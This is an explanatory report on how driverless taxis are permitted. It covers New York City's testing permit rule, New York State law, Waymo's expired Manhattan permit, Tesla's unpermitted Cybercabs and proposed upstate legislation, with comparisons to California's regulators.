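# How cities permit driverless taxis: New York City's testing rules and how other places compare

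## What is a driverless taxi, and what does a permit decide?

A robotaxi is a taxi or app-hailed car in which an automated driving system does the driving. It is driverless when nobody inside has the job of driving it or taking over. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States, and by late 2026 its cars were carrying passengers in about 15 American cities with the driver's seat empty. New York City is not one of them, and New York State law requires a person in the car, ready to take control, whenever the system is running. The city Department of Transportation's web page *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* lists Waymo as the only company with a testing permit and gives the permit's end date as 31 March 2026.

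Permits account for much of that difference. What a permit allows depends on some technical distinctions, most importantly whether a car helps a driver or replaces one.

### Supervised systems and automated driving systems

Many cars on sale can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for miles at a time, but they are not driverless, because a human driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. The usual measure of driving automation is the 0-to-5 scale in standard J3016, published by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

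| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steering or speed, not both | Drive and watch the road |
| 2 | Steering and speed together | Watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for a request |
| 3 | All of the driving, within set conditions | Stay in the driver's seat and take over on request |
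| 4 | All of the driving, within set conditions, including bringing the car to a safe stop | Nothing |
| 5 | All of the driving, wherever and whenever a person could drive | Nothing |

A car's level of automation determines who has to respond when the software can't handle something, for example on a four-mile or so trip down the west side of Manhattan, from 96th Street to Union Square, on a wet weekday evening. With a Level 2 (supervised) system, a licensed driver sits at the wheel while the software follows the lane and keeps its distance from other vehicles. If a delivery van pulls out and the software misses it, the driver has to brake, perhaps without warning. With a Level 3 system, the driver could look away for part of the trip but would have to take the wheel when the car issued a request. At Level 4, the traveler can sit in the back with nobody in front. If the software can't handle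 the van or the rain, the car has to reach safety on its own.

Today's robotaxis are Level 4, which means an automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over.

Legal definitions can set a slightly lower threshold. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), a draft of the state Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for commercial service, counts Levels 3, 4 and 5 as autonomous and leaves out systems that only assist a driver. A company whose product is one of these assistance systems needs no autonomous-vehicle permit. A Level 4 car being tested with a trained safety driver in the front seat looks, from the sidewalk, much like a Level 2 car with its owner at the wheel. The DMV does not have to rely on a company's own label when it classifies a vehicle. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules the state adopted in 2026, lists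 evidence that officials may use, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other regulators and press coverage.

### Operating conditions and the safe stop

Nobody runs a taxi service at Level 5. Every robotaxi works within its operating conditions, which are the places, hours, weather and road types its makers designed the system for. Technical standards and many laws call these conditions the "operational design domain". New York State bill A11500, which would let driverless cars run in the upstate counties of Albany and Rensselaer, also uses the term. Its definition covers environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

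Permits turn these conditions into legal limits, which can differ greatly between two companies in the same city. In early 2022 California let Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, charge fares with a safety driver aboard. Cruise could run on selected San Francisco streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour, according to Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022). Waymo could run at any hour and at up to 65 miles per hour in designated parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain.

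A permit may also cover a smaller area than the car could handle. Waymo's New York permit stopped at 112th Street in Manhattan, so a test car could drive from 96th Street to Union Square but not up to 125th Street.

The car makes a safe stop when a trip leaves the operating conditions or something breaks, for example if the cameras fail at 59th Street. Bill A11500 uses the standards' term, "minimal risk condition", for the state the car reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish the trip. The bill would require at least two distinct kinds of sensor so that the car can reach that state without a driver and keep avoiding obstacles after its cameras fail.

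That definition doesn't require the car to leave the traffic lane, so a robotaxi that stops in the middle of Seventh Avenue may meet it and still block a bus or an ambulance. A regulator that cares about traffic and emergency access therefore has to require more than a safe stop. California now collects data on immobilized vehicles, requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and lets local emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area.

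### From the first test to the paid ride

Companies usually reach paid service in four steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, carrying passengers, and charging them. California sets out these steps in detail and divides responsibility for them between two agencies.

The California DMV decides whether the car may drive. Its rules, finalized in April 2026, require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase takes at least 50,000 miles for an ordinary car, for a total of 100,000 before driverless commercial service can begin, according to Inside Global Tech. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose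 an unreasonable risk. Fifty thousand miles of testing will expose a system that fails every few hundred miles, but serious crashes are so rare that a dangerous system could easily finish without one.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses charter and app-based carriers, decides whether the car may carry the public. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company in a pilot program can carry passengers but cannot charge them, while a company in a deployment program can collect fares. Each program has a version with a safety driver and one without, and a company needs the matching DMV permit first. Waymo, though an established operator, still needed approval for a filing it made under the fare rules on 28 January, which CPUC (2026) granted in a disposition letter on 14 August. The commission is also revising the rules, and CPUC's *Track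 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal by one of its commissioners, went out for comment in September.

Each step adds a different risk. Testing with a safety driver exposes other road users to unfinished software and relies on one person to catch its mistakes. That person has to watch the street, the car's steering and braking, and the system's decisions simultaneously for hours.

Without a safety driver, nobody in the car can correct an error. Staff in a remote center may be able to advise a stuck vehicle, but the driving system has to respond on its own when a child runs into the road. For the first time, police officers and firefighters also have to deal with a car that has no one in it to talk to.

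Carrying passengers creates problems that have little to do with driving. A rider may fall ill, leave a door open, or want to get out when the car has stopped in a bad place. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) therefore requires companies to maintain a working link between riders and remote staff throughout a driverless pilot trip, and to have a passenger safety plan before the service starts.

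Charging a fare changes almost nothing about a single ride, but it gives the company a reason to run more cars on more streets for more hours. Because the cars in a fleet run much the same software, a fault in one is likely to exist in many others. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame in November 2026.

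### Who regulates what

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, states regulate drivers and road use, and cities manage their streets and often license taxis. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the design standards that new cars must meet and oversees recalls, such as Waymo's recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 to stop them driving into highway construction zones. States register cars, license drivers, set insurance requirements and write traffic law, so they generally decide whether a car may operate without a human driver. Cities' authority over robotaxis varies by state. In New York, a robotaxi company would deal with the state DMV, the city's Department of Transportation and its Taxi and Limousine Commission, whereas in California a state commission regulates passenger service.

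Getting one approval does not guarantee the others. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox won federal clearance in July 2026 to charge for rides in cars with no steering wheel, but it still needed state and local consent (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists only pilot permits for Zoox, which do not allow it to charge fares.

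### Where robotaxis carried the public in late 2026

Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), published in November. In February, the company's figure was more than 400,000 across six metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

Companies in California file ride counts with the CPUC, which allows an official check on these numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. If the national total was near half a million a week, roughly seven in ten Waymo rides took place in California.

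Sources differ on how many cities Waymo serves. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, gives 15 cities, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas, probably because the first figure is for cities and the second for metropolitan regions. Launch dates are also ambiguous. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a car, although the company had already carried hundreds of thousands of riders in those cities.

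Fleet sizes vary widely between cities. Waymo does not publish a breakdown, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from September of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Nashville and Dallas had around 100 each, and Denver had a few dozen. New York's permit covered eight cars.

Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Zoox has been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Tesla is also trying to catch up. Chinese companies run robotaxi services in Chinese cities, and Waymo plans to operate in London and Tokyo.

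### Five things a permit can control

Under all these arrangements, the government decides the same five things: who is on board, where and when the car may run, what the company must report, who pays for harm, and how it can revoke permission.

Whether a permit requires a safety driver matters most to the business. A service that must keep a trained employee in every front seat pays the wages of an ordinary taxi company plus the cost of the technology, so the rule allows testing but makes a commercial robotaxi service hard to justify.

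A permit sets the streets, hours, speeds and weather in which driverless taxis may operate, and often the number of cars. These limits are rarely permanent. Under California's 2026 rules, a company must have its permit modified for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation.

A permit's reporting rules determine what the regulator can know about the service. California now requires data on collisions, miles traveled, system failures, immobilized cars and hard braking. Where a permit requires little data, officials depend on what the company chooses to publish and what bystanders film. In November 2026, another driver's video spread widely after a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

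To get a permit, a company usually has to prove that it can pay for harm its taxis cause. California accepts an insurance policy, a surety bond or evidence that the company can cover losses itself. This protects injured people from a company that can't pay, but liability law determines who was at fault.

A permit can be suspended, restricted or left to expire. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and the CPUC still lists all three of its passenger permits as suspended. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", but let the service continue on ordinary streets. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, and kept testing on freeways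 with a specialist behind the wheel, a return to the first step for that type of road. Its New York permit expired on the date written into it.

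## What does New York require before a self-driving car may be tested in the city?

A company needs a permit from the state DMV, then another from the city's Department of Transportation (the city DOT), and it must keep a licensed person in the driver's seat of every test car. New York has no later stage in which the car may operate without that person. A company that also wants to charge for rides is subject to the rules of the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), which don't currently allow self-driving cars in for-hire service.

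### The state's permission

New York requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel, so a safety driver who let go during a test would ordinarily break the law. In April 2017 the state legislature let the commissioner of motor vehicles approve demonstrations and tests of self-driving technology on public roads, under a provision of the state budget (Part FF of chapter 55 of that year's laws). According to FleetOwner's *New York approves one year autonomous vehicle pilot program*, the provision also temporarily relaxed the one-hand rule. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2017) told prospective applicants that the person in the driver's seat could let go of the wheel but had to be ready to take control.

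The exception covers only approved tests. All other drivers, including those whose cars have a supervised driving system, still have to hold the wheel.

The DMV began taking applications in May 2017. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that an applicant had to be a maker of the technology or a company working with one. It had to list each car, insure the cars for $5 million, meet federal safety standards and state inspection rules, and keep a licensed driver in the driver's seat at all times on public roads. The early program also had tighter conditions, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. In 2017, a company had to give the State Police its planned route to the nearest tenth of a mile, stay out of school and construction zones, and put a second person in the passenger seat. The police had to supervise every test directly.

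By 2018 applicants also had to submit a law enforcement interaction plan, which tells police officers and firefighters how to deal with the car in an emergency or a traffic stop (the U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Authorization* summarizes that version of the law). The city still asks every applicant for a copy.

The 2017 law was an experiment due to end on 1 April 2018, but legislators have renewed it repeatedly. In 2024 they extended it to 1 April 2026. The 2026 budget act, New York State Legislature's *S. 9008--C* (2026), extended it to 1 April 2028.

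That last renewal came after the old expiry date, so the DMV's power to approve tests probably lapsed for about eight weeks. New York's fiscal year starts on 1 April, but the 2026 budget did not pass until late May. A stopgap law introduced on 30 March, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A10761* (2026), extended certain DMV fees and funding but not the testing law. The budget was still unfinished on 14 May, and another stopgap, New York State Assembly's *An Act making appropriations for the support of government* (2026), dealt with spending.

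Legislators could have closed the gap retroactively in the budget act, as they did for other programs. Parts A and B of the act, which extend DMV fees and an online driving course, apply as if they had been in force since 1 April 2026. Part E, which extends the testing law, has no such wording and takes effect "immediately". In January, the governor's office's *Transportation, Economic Development and Environmental Conservation Article VII Legislation Memorandum in Support* had described the bill as necessary for the state to continue testing. The same proposal included a pilot for driverless taxis outside New York City, but the governor later dropped the pilot, so the enacted Part E changes only the law's expiration date.

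Waymo's conduct that spring is consistent with a lapse. In early April, West Side Spirit's *Waymo's Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* reported that Waymo's state and city permits had both expired and that the company hoped the budget would restore the state permit. Nobody else held a city permit, so the gap probably stopped few tests, but another gap could matter more. The first renewal was also late, since the Department of Energy dates that amendment to 12 April 2018. A company planning a test that runs past 1 April 2028 would have to allow for another late budget.

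### Why the city added its own permit

Until 2021 the state alone decided who could test on New York City's streets. Norton Rose Fulbright warned in 2017 that the DMV could approve an application without notifying the city DOT, and this problem led to the city's rule. In NYC DOT's *Notice of Adoption* (2021), then-commissioner Henry Gutman wrote that a company had already begun testing, and that the city had no part in reviewing state applications and was not told when the state was about to approve one. The city also wanted a say in where tests happened, based on how many pedestrians an area had.

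Gutman used these facts to justify skipping the usual wait before a new rule takes effect. The rule, section 4-17 of Title 34 of the Rules of the City of New York (34 RCNY 4-17), came into force on 7 September 2021, six days after the public hearing.

The city opened applications for its permit program much later, on 28 March 2024. *Mayor Adams Releases Requirements, Opens Permit Applications for Responsible Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2024) gives broader reasons for having a program. Officials said that driver error and distraction contribute to many crashes, so the technology might make streets safer. They also expected it to arrive whether New Yorkers liked it or not, and wanted rules in place first.

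### From the first form to the first drive

Eastline, a hypothetical company, has tested its six cars in two other cities. It wants to start driving them between 96th Street and Union Square on Monday, 3 May 2027.

Eastline first applies to the state DMV, filing the application form, an addendum and its law enforcement interaction plan. It needs approval for each of the six cars. The city will not consider Eastline's application without the state's approval.

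Eastline then applies to the city DOT and pays a fee of $5,000 a year. NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicle Demonstration or Testing Permit Program Application Checklist* lists the required paperwork, much of which concerns what the company has done elsewhere. Eastline has to report how many miles its cars have driven with and without a safety driver, and whether they carried passengers. It must list every testing or operating permit it has held and every crash in the past three years, down to minor property damage. It also has to report how often in the past 12 months its cars or safety drivers broke certain traffic rules, such as speeding, failing to yield to a pedestrian or blocking a lane.

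In its testing plan, Eastline states the purpose of the test, the largest number of cars it will use, the start date, and the operating conditions. It must also disclose any tests it plans within 25 miles of the city, such as a parallel program in Newark.

The safety plan is mostly about the safety drivers. Eastline must certify that it recruits and trains them under two industry documents from SAE International, one on selecting, training and overseeing safety drivers and the other, J3018, on road tests of prototypes. According to the Mayor's Office, the practices include background checks, training on the particular system, and frequent breaks to keep drivers alert. Eastline must also explain what its safety drivers will do when hardware or software fails, and how it will work with the police and the city DOT when something goes wrong.

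The training standards got into the rule partly through public comment. Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle automation safety at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the city to require the J3018 standard in a comment on the proposed rule's web page, NYC DOT's *Autonomous (Self-Driving) Vehicles* (2021). He argued that putting someone in the driver's seat was not enough, and cited the pedestrian killed during a test in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The final rule names the standard.

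Eastline's insurance must include at least $5 million of automobile cover for any test vehicle, with minimums of $3 million for personal liability and $2 million for property damage. These two minimums are probably a breakdown of the total, since they add up to $5 million, but the rule doesn't specify this. Eastline must also indemnify the city, covering its legal costs and liabilities if someone sues over the tests.

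The rule sets no deadline for the city DOT's decision. The department can refuse a company that

- has an unsafe record in New York or another city
- leaves out a required certification
- does not give adequate proof of insurance
- has broken the conditions of an earlier permit
- does not follow the safety plan or police plan that it submitted.

It can also turn down an incomplete application. Eastline would then have 15 days to appeal to the commissioner, who has 30 days to rule.

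Even if the city approves its application, Eastline can't start testing right away. At least 20 business days before testing starts, it must send the city DOT a list of its cars and a roster of its safety drivers, with license numbers and the date each one finished training. It must also take city officials on a test drive at least 10 business days before the start. To begin on 3 May, Eastline would have to send the documents by Monday, 5 April, and hold the test drive by Monday, 19 April. The rule requires a supervised demonstration in every area where a company plans to test. If Eastline later wanted to add Downtown Brooklyn, it would have to seek approval for the new area and drive there under the department's supervision before testing there.

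On 3 May Eastline's first car leaves 96th Street with a safety driver at the wheel. The company may operate only in the approved areas and at the approved times, and it needs permission to add a seventh car or start an hour earlier. It must send the city regular data and report any crash within four hours. The permit lasts one year. Before renewing it, the city DOT reviews the company's safety performance and whether it kept to the conditions.

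The city DOT can suspend or revoke the permit if Eastline breaks the rule, the permit's terms or any other applicable law. Normally the company gets a hearing first, within five business days. If the breach concerns safety, the department can act at once and hold the hearing within two business days. Either way, testing has to stop within 24 hours. By signing the application form, Eastline also accepts that the department may suspend its authority after any occurrence in the tests that officials think raises a public health or safety concern, even if the company broke no rule.

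The fine for testing without a permit is $5,000 a day. In 2021, Ramond Lin, a member of the public, urged the city to base fines on a percentage of a company's total value instead. Lin had a point, because a company that tested without a permit every day for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large technology firm could treat as a cost of doing business. An established company probably has more to fear from being refused future permits, since the city can count an unsafe record or a broken permit condition against it.

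### "More safely than a human driver"

The most disputed part of the application requires the technology's developer to certify that, based on its earlier evaluations, the test cars will operate in New York City "more safely than a human driver". The developer must attach evidence of previous road testing, information on crashes, and documents showing how the system performed in places similar to the proposed area.

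The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticized this requirement as soon as the rule took effect. Its article *New York City's misguided automated vehicle rules* argued that developers could not know how to meet it, because the city had not said which human driver it meant or how to measure that driver's safety. Crash statistics for the average driver include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. A minority of drivers also has a large share of the crashes, so most people drive better than the average. A self-driving car could therefore be safer than the average driver but less safe than the typical sober New Yorker. Comparing the car with the best drivers, or with an ideal crash rate, causes other problems, and the article cited a RAND Corporation study in which experts doubted that any comparison with human drivers would mean much.

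Matthew Daus, a former head of the TLC who was then president of the International Association of Transportation Regulators, objected on different grounds. In testimony to the city, Daus called the standard unique and said it went beyond state law and the local laws of any other city. Daus said the same of the cybersecurity requirement, the supervised demonstration, the limits on areas and the indemnity, and warned that companies might test elsewhere.

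The city gave a partial answer in the notice that adopted the rule, saying officials would judge the car, the safety driver and the company's safety procedures "collectively". On the application form, the company likewise certifies that its cars "combined with the actions of" its safety drivers will be safer than a human driver.

This makes the promise much easier to keep. Eastline claims only that its software and a trained, rested, sober person watching the road will together drive better than a person alone, not that the software would do so by itself. A system that makes a serious mistake every ten miles could qualify if the safety driver caught every one. The certification is therefore little evidence that the car would be safe without a safety driver, and it depends heavily on how well people can supervise a machine for hours.

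The collective reading does not solve the measurement problem that Reason Foundation raised. The rule doesn't require anyone to specify which human driver the pair is safer than, or by how much, and it gives officials no test for checking the claim. The listed grounds for refusal do not include the department finding the safety claim unconvincing. The closest are an unsafe record or perhaps incomplete supporting documents.

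Most of the rest works in the same way, with the company vouching for itself.

| What the company must show | How it shows it |
|---|---|
| State approval | Copies of the DMV permit and application |
| Safer driving than a human driver's | Signed certification, with testing and crash history |
| Trained safety drivers | Signed certification, training records and a roster |
| Protection against hacking | Signed certification |
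| Federal and state vehicle standards | Signed certification, or details of an exemption |
| Insurance | Proof of the policies |
| Ability to drive in the proposed area | Test drive with city officials |

The test drive is the only item on the list in which city officials watch the car perform. They can see whether it handles double-parked trucks and crowded crosswalks on an ordinary day, but a few trips are not enough to tell how often it would hit someone.

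Self-certification is still useful because the company must make its claim in writing and attach its crash history, and an executive must sign that the application is true and complete. If the cars then do badly, the city can use that document against the company. Developers dislike the claim for this reason, since they would be signing a promise about safety that they can't prove in advance.

As of September 2026, Waymo was the only company that had met this requirement and received a permit. That fits the critics' prediction that the requirement would keep companies away, but the state's safety-driver rule could explain it just as well, because a company has less reason to learn New York's streets if it has no prospect of running a driverless service there.

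### Taxi licensing and supervised cars

Rule 4-17 covers testing and does not mention passengers. NYC DOT says that to use its cars as taxis, Eastline and its safety drivers would have to follow the TLC's rules and hold TLC licenses. But the TLC's position in September 2026 was that its rules did not allow autonomous vehicles in for-hire service, according to *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026). Eastline could therefore complete every step above and still be unable to sell rides, even with a licensed taxi driver in the front seat.

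The permit system also has a gap for cars that officials class as supervised. In late summer 2026, New Yorkers began to see Tesla Cybercabs, which the company runs as driverless taxis in other states. The ones in New York had steering wheels and people sitting behind them. Tesla had neither a city permit nor a pending application with the state DMV. Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that the city DOT learned of the cars by spotting them on the road, then concluded that Tesla didn't need a permit because it was testing a Level 2 system.

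The rule's own definition is broader, covering technology that can perform "part or all of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis", which fits a Level 2 system too. The state's program also initially covered such systems. Norton Rose Fulbright listed Levels 1 to 4 as eligible for testing in 2017. Based on the wording alone, the city could have argued that Tesla was testing autonomous vehicle technology.

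One reason for the narrower reading is that the definition, taken literally, would cover every carmaker that tries out a new lane-keeping feature in Queens. Another is that the rule places the duty to get a city permit on companies that already have state approval, which Tesla had not requested. That wording makes it unclear what the city could do about a company that tests without seeking state approval, although the $5,000 fine applies to anyone who tests without a permit.

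New York required Waymo to document its crash history, train its safety drivers to an outside standard and give officials a ride. It required none of this of Tesla, which is a little odd because Tesla's system needs closer watching, while Waymo's can do all of the driving. The person in a Cybercab is still subject to the old law that requires a hand on the wheel.

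## What has happened since companies began asking to run in New York?

Waymo tested eight cars in New York City for about seven months and then had to stop. During those months the governor proposed allowing driverless taxis in the rest of the state, then dropped the idea five weeks later. In late summer 2026 Tesla began driving its Cybercabs around the city without a permit.

### The only permit holder

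Nobody seems to have applied in the first months after the city opened its permit program in March 2024. That April, the journalist Parmar filed a public records request, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), for every application the city DOT had received. The department missed its own target date in October and later replied that a search had found no such records.

Waymo's application became public in June 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Applies for NYC Testing Permit, Sending Uber and Lyft Shares Lower* (2025) reported that the company wanted to test in Manhattan with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Uber and Lyft shares fell on the news, although New York had no rules allowing Waymo to carry paying passengers. Waymo also planned to have people drive its cars manually in the city regardless of what officials decided. Manual driving needs no testing permit, so a company can record the streets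 for months before applying for one.

On 22 August 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that it had the permit, the first that NYC DOT had issued. It allowed eight Jaguar I-PACEs in Manhattan south of 112th Street and in part of Downtown Brooklyn. NYC DOT gives the Brooklyn limits as Atlantic Avenue to the south and Carlton Avenue to the east, so the cars could not go as far as Prospect Park. Newsday reported that every car had a safety driver and none carried passengers.

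The city's rule sets a one-year term for each permit and doesn't provide for a shorter one, but the city has extended Waymo's permit a few months at a time. Waymo announced on 1 October that the city had extended the permit to the end of 2025 (Tech Brew, *Waymo gets the OK to keep testing tech on NYC streets*, 2025), which suggests that the first term was only about six weeks long. A later extension took it to 31 March 2026.

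The last of those dates is easy to explain, because a full year from August 2025 would have run past the end of the state's testing law. The two earlier dates are harder to explain, and the reasons suggested here are guesses. Officials may have wanted a short trial before granting more time. The December date was the last day of Mayor Eric Adams's term, so the department may have preferred to leave a longer commitment to the next administration.

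Little is public about how the cars performed. Waymo told Khalifeh that it had driven thousands of autonomous miles, submitted 10 reports and met the city DOT more than 20 times. The department told THE CITY, whose article West Side Spirit reprinted, that Waymo had reported no collisions involving the eight cars. Waymo declined to share its findings with THE CITY's reporter.

The clean record is weak evidence that the software is safe. Several thousand miles is roughly what one American driver covers in a year, and most drivers don't crash in a given year. The safety drivers may also have prevented collisions that the software would have caused. The number of times they had to take over would be more useful, and the city should already have it, because its rule requires permit holders to report every takeover.

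That count could also help settle a disagreement about whether experience in other cities carries over to New York. A Waymo spokesperson told THE CITY that testing in the two boroughs shared "strong foundational similarities" with the company's work in San Francisco and elsewhere. Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner who runs a transportation research program at Hunter College, disagreed, citing New York's aggressive pedestrians, its large older population and its e-bikes, some of which go 30 miles per hour. If the safety drivers took over much more often in Manhattan than in San Francisco, Schwartz would have a strong case.

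### Why the tests ended

When Waymo's permits expired, the Transport Workers Union told its members that the city had "declined to renew" them. Its president, John Samuelsen, credited Mayor Zohran Mamdani with standing up for workers. The union cited an article on the news site THE CITY for its claim about the renewal, but the article reported only that the permits had expired.

The state law's expiry date explains why the tests stopped when they did, but not why they did not restart. Legislators renewed the law in late May, and Waymo had said it would then evaluate its operations in the city. By September Waymo still had no permit, and its cars were collecting data with the self-driving system off, according to Khalifeh. Either the company has not asked for a new permit or the city has not granted one. Waymo has less reason to ask than it did in 2025, because more supervised miles in Manhattan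 would not bring it closer to selling rides there.

Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, has avoided a firm answer. Gizmodo's *Waymo Has Stopped Testing Its Robotaxis in New York City* described him as noncommittal about what comes next. In an April commentary, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, Zipper (2026) saw no eagerness from the mayor to revive the tests. The clearest statement of policy came from Vin Barone, a city DOT spokesperson, who told THE CITY that safety was the top priority and that "any AV policy decisions will center workers and their well-being." The city could refuse Waymo on that basis or grant it a permit with conditions about jobs. Samuelsen's praise implies that the question is closed, but Barone's statement doesn't go that far.

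### The governor's plan for the rest of the state

In January 2026, while the tests were still running, Governor Kathy Hochul included a plan for commercial robotaxis outside New York City in her budget proposal. According to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026), the plan would let companies apply to the DMV to run pilot services with no human operator in the car. They would have to show community support first, and according to Newsday, they could start charging passengers after one year. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) reported that municipalities would have to opt in and that each company the state selected would pay a $1 million fee.

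The fee is 200 times what the city charges for a testing permit. It would have made little difference to Waymo, which raised $16 billion in February, but it might have deterred a small company.

The proposal let the commissioner of motor vehicles decide what counted as "local support." A group of organizations objected in a February memo, *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization* (2026), and wanted the legislature to define support as a resolution by the town or village board, city council or county legislature. A commissioner could accept letters from a few local businesses, whereas a resolution needs a vote by elected officials.

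Waymo welcomed the plan at once. Its head of public policy, Justin Kintz, called it "a transformative moment for New York's transportation system," according to Land Line's *New York tees up autonomous vehicle expansion as Texas races ahead*. Jeremy Cooney, the Rochester Democrat who chairs the state Senate's transportation committee, also supported it, as did some business groups and disability advocates. Kevin Schwab of CenterState CEO, an economic development nonprofit, told Streetsblog Empire State that driverless cars could fill gaps in places that lack the city's density and transit, which was probably the best argument for leaving the city out.

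Taxi drivers, unions and some legislators opposed the plan, mostly because it threatened drivers' livelihoods. Street safety advocates were skeptical too. Samuelsen objected that Waymos had blocked first responders, endangered children near school buses and stopped working during a power outage in San Francisco. Waymo has acknowledged that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses that were loading in Austin, Texas.

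The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents app-based drivers and has Uber's support, also opposed the plan and wanted a statewide ban. Uber funded groups on both sides of the argument. *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (Kachwala, 2026) quotes the head of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, in favor of the plan, and the accompanying editor's note lists Uber and Google among that group's funders.

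Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February. Her spokesperson, Sean Butler, said that after conversations with stakeholders, including legislators, "it was clear that the support was not there."

The timing of the withdrawal surprised people in Albany. Neither chamber had yet published its response to the budget, and the political strategist Jack O'Donnell told Streetsblog Empire State that dropping one's own initiative at that stage seemed almost unprecedented. Karines Reyes, a Bronx Assembly member who opposed the plan, said she and her colleagues had not yet met to discuss it, and suggested the governor was hearing from people outside the legislature. The legislature never voted on the plan, so nobody knows how many members would have supported it. The withdrawal is stronger evidence that opponents were well organized, in a year when Hochul was running for re-election, than that a settled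 majority opposed robotaxis.

In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) used New York Times reporting to argue that politicians, unions and the taxi lobby had kept the company out of the city, and that the obstacles were "structural, not temporary." Opposition from those groups helps explain why the law has not changed. But even if Hochul's plan had passed, Waymo would still have needed a person at the wheel in the city, and the taxi commission would still have barred its cars from for-hire work.

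### Bills for and against

Legislators had tried for years to change the law by other means. A 2021 bill would have removed the human driver requirement for cars that were insured and met certain other conditions, but it never advanced. After Hochul's reversal, Cooney said he would work on legislation outside the budget.

Bill A11500 appeared in the Assembly after March 2026, judging by its number. It would allow driverless cars in Albany County, which includes the state capital, and Rensselaer County, which includes Troy, across the Hudson. The text published by the New York State Senate is much less strict with companies than Hochul's plan was.

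| | Hochul's proposal | Bill A11500 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Everywhere outside New York City | Albany and Rensselaer counties |
| Before the first driverless trip | DMV approval, a $1 million fee and proof of local support | A plan for dealing with the police and proof of insurance |
| Local governments | Could choose whether to opt in | Could not add rules, taxes or fees |
| Paid rides | After one year | No waiting period |
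| End date | Pilot program | 1 July 2028 |

Under A11500, a company would send the DMV a plan instead of applying for a permit to run without a driver. The plan would explain how police can reach the company's support staff, tow the car and tell whether the automated driving system is on. The car would have to be able to obey traffic law "when reasonable to do so." The bill does not define "reasonable," so a company and a police officer could easily disagree about whether a car may cross a double yellow line to get around a delivery truck.

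The system would count as the licensed driver, and the car's owner would be liable for traffic violations. A police officer who saw a driverless car run a red light would not have to stop it, because the municipality could mail the notice to the owner.

The requirement for at least two kinds of sensor would probably keep Tesla out. Tesla has built its system around cameras, whereas Waymo's cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

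Two of the bill's clauses would apply well beyond the two counties. One lets people anywhere in the state use a system that does all the driving but prompts the driver to take over when it can't continue, which is roughly Level 3. The other bars municipalities from keeping rules specific to automated driving systems beyond the bill's requirements. Taken literally, that would cancel New York City's testing permit, along with its fee and supervised test drive. A court might decide that legislators didn't intend this in a two-county experiment, but nothing in the clause limits it to those counties.

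A11500 does not appear to have become law. In September 2026, Khalifeh reported that state law still required a human driver, and Jefferson (2026) wrote in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that no company had approval for driverless service anywhere in the state.

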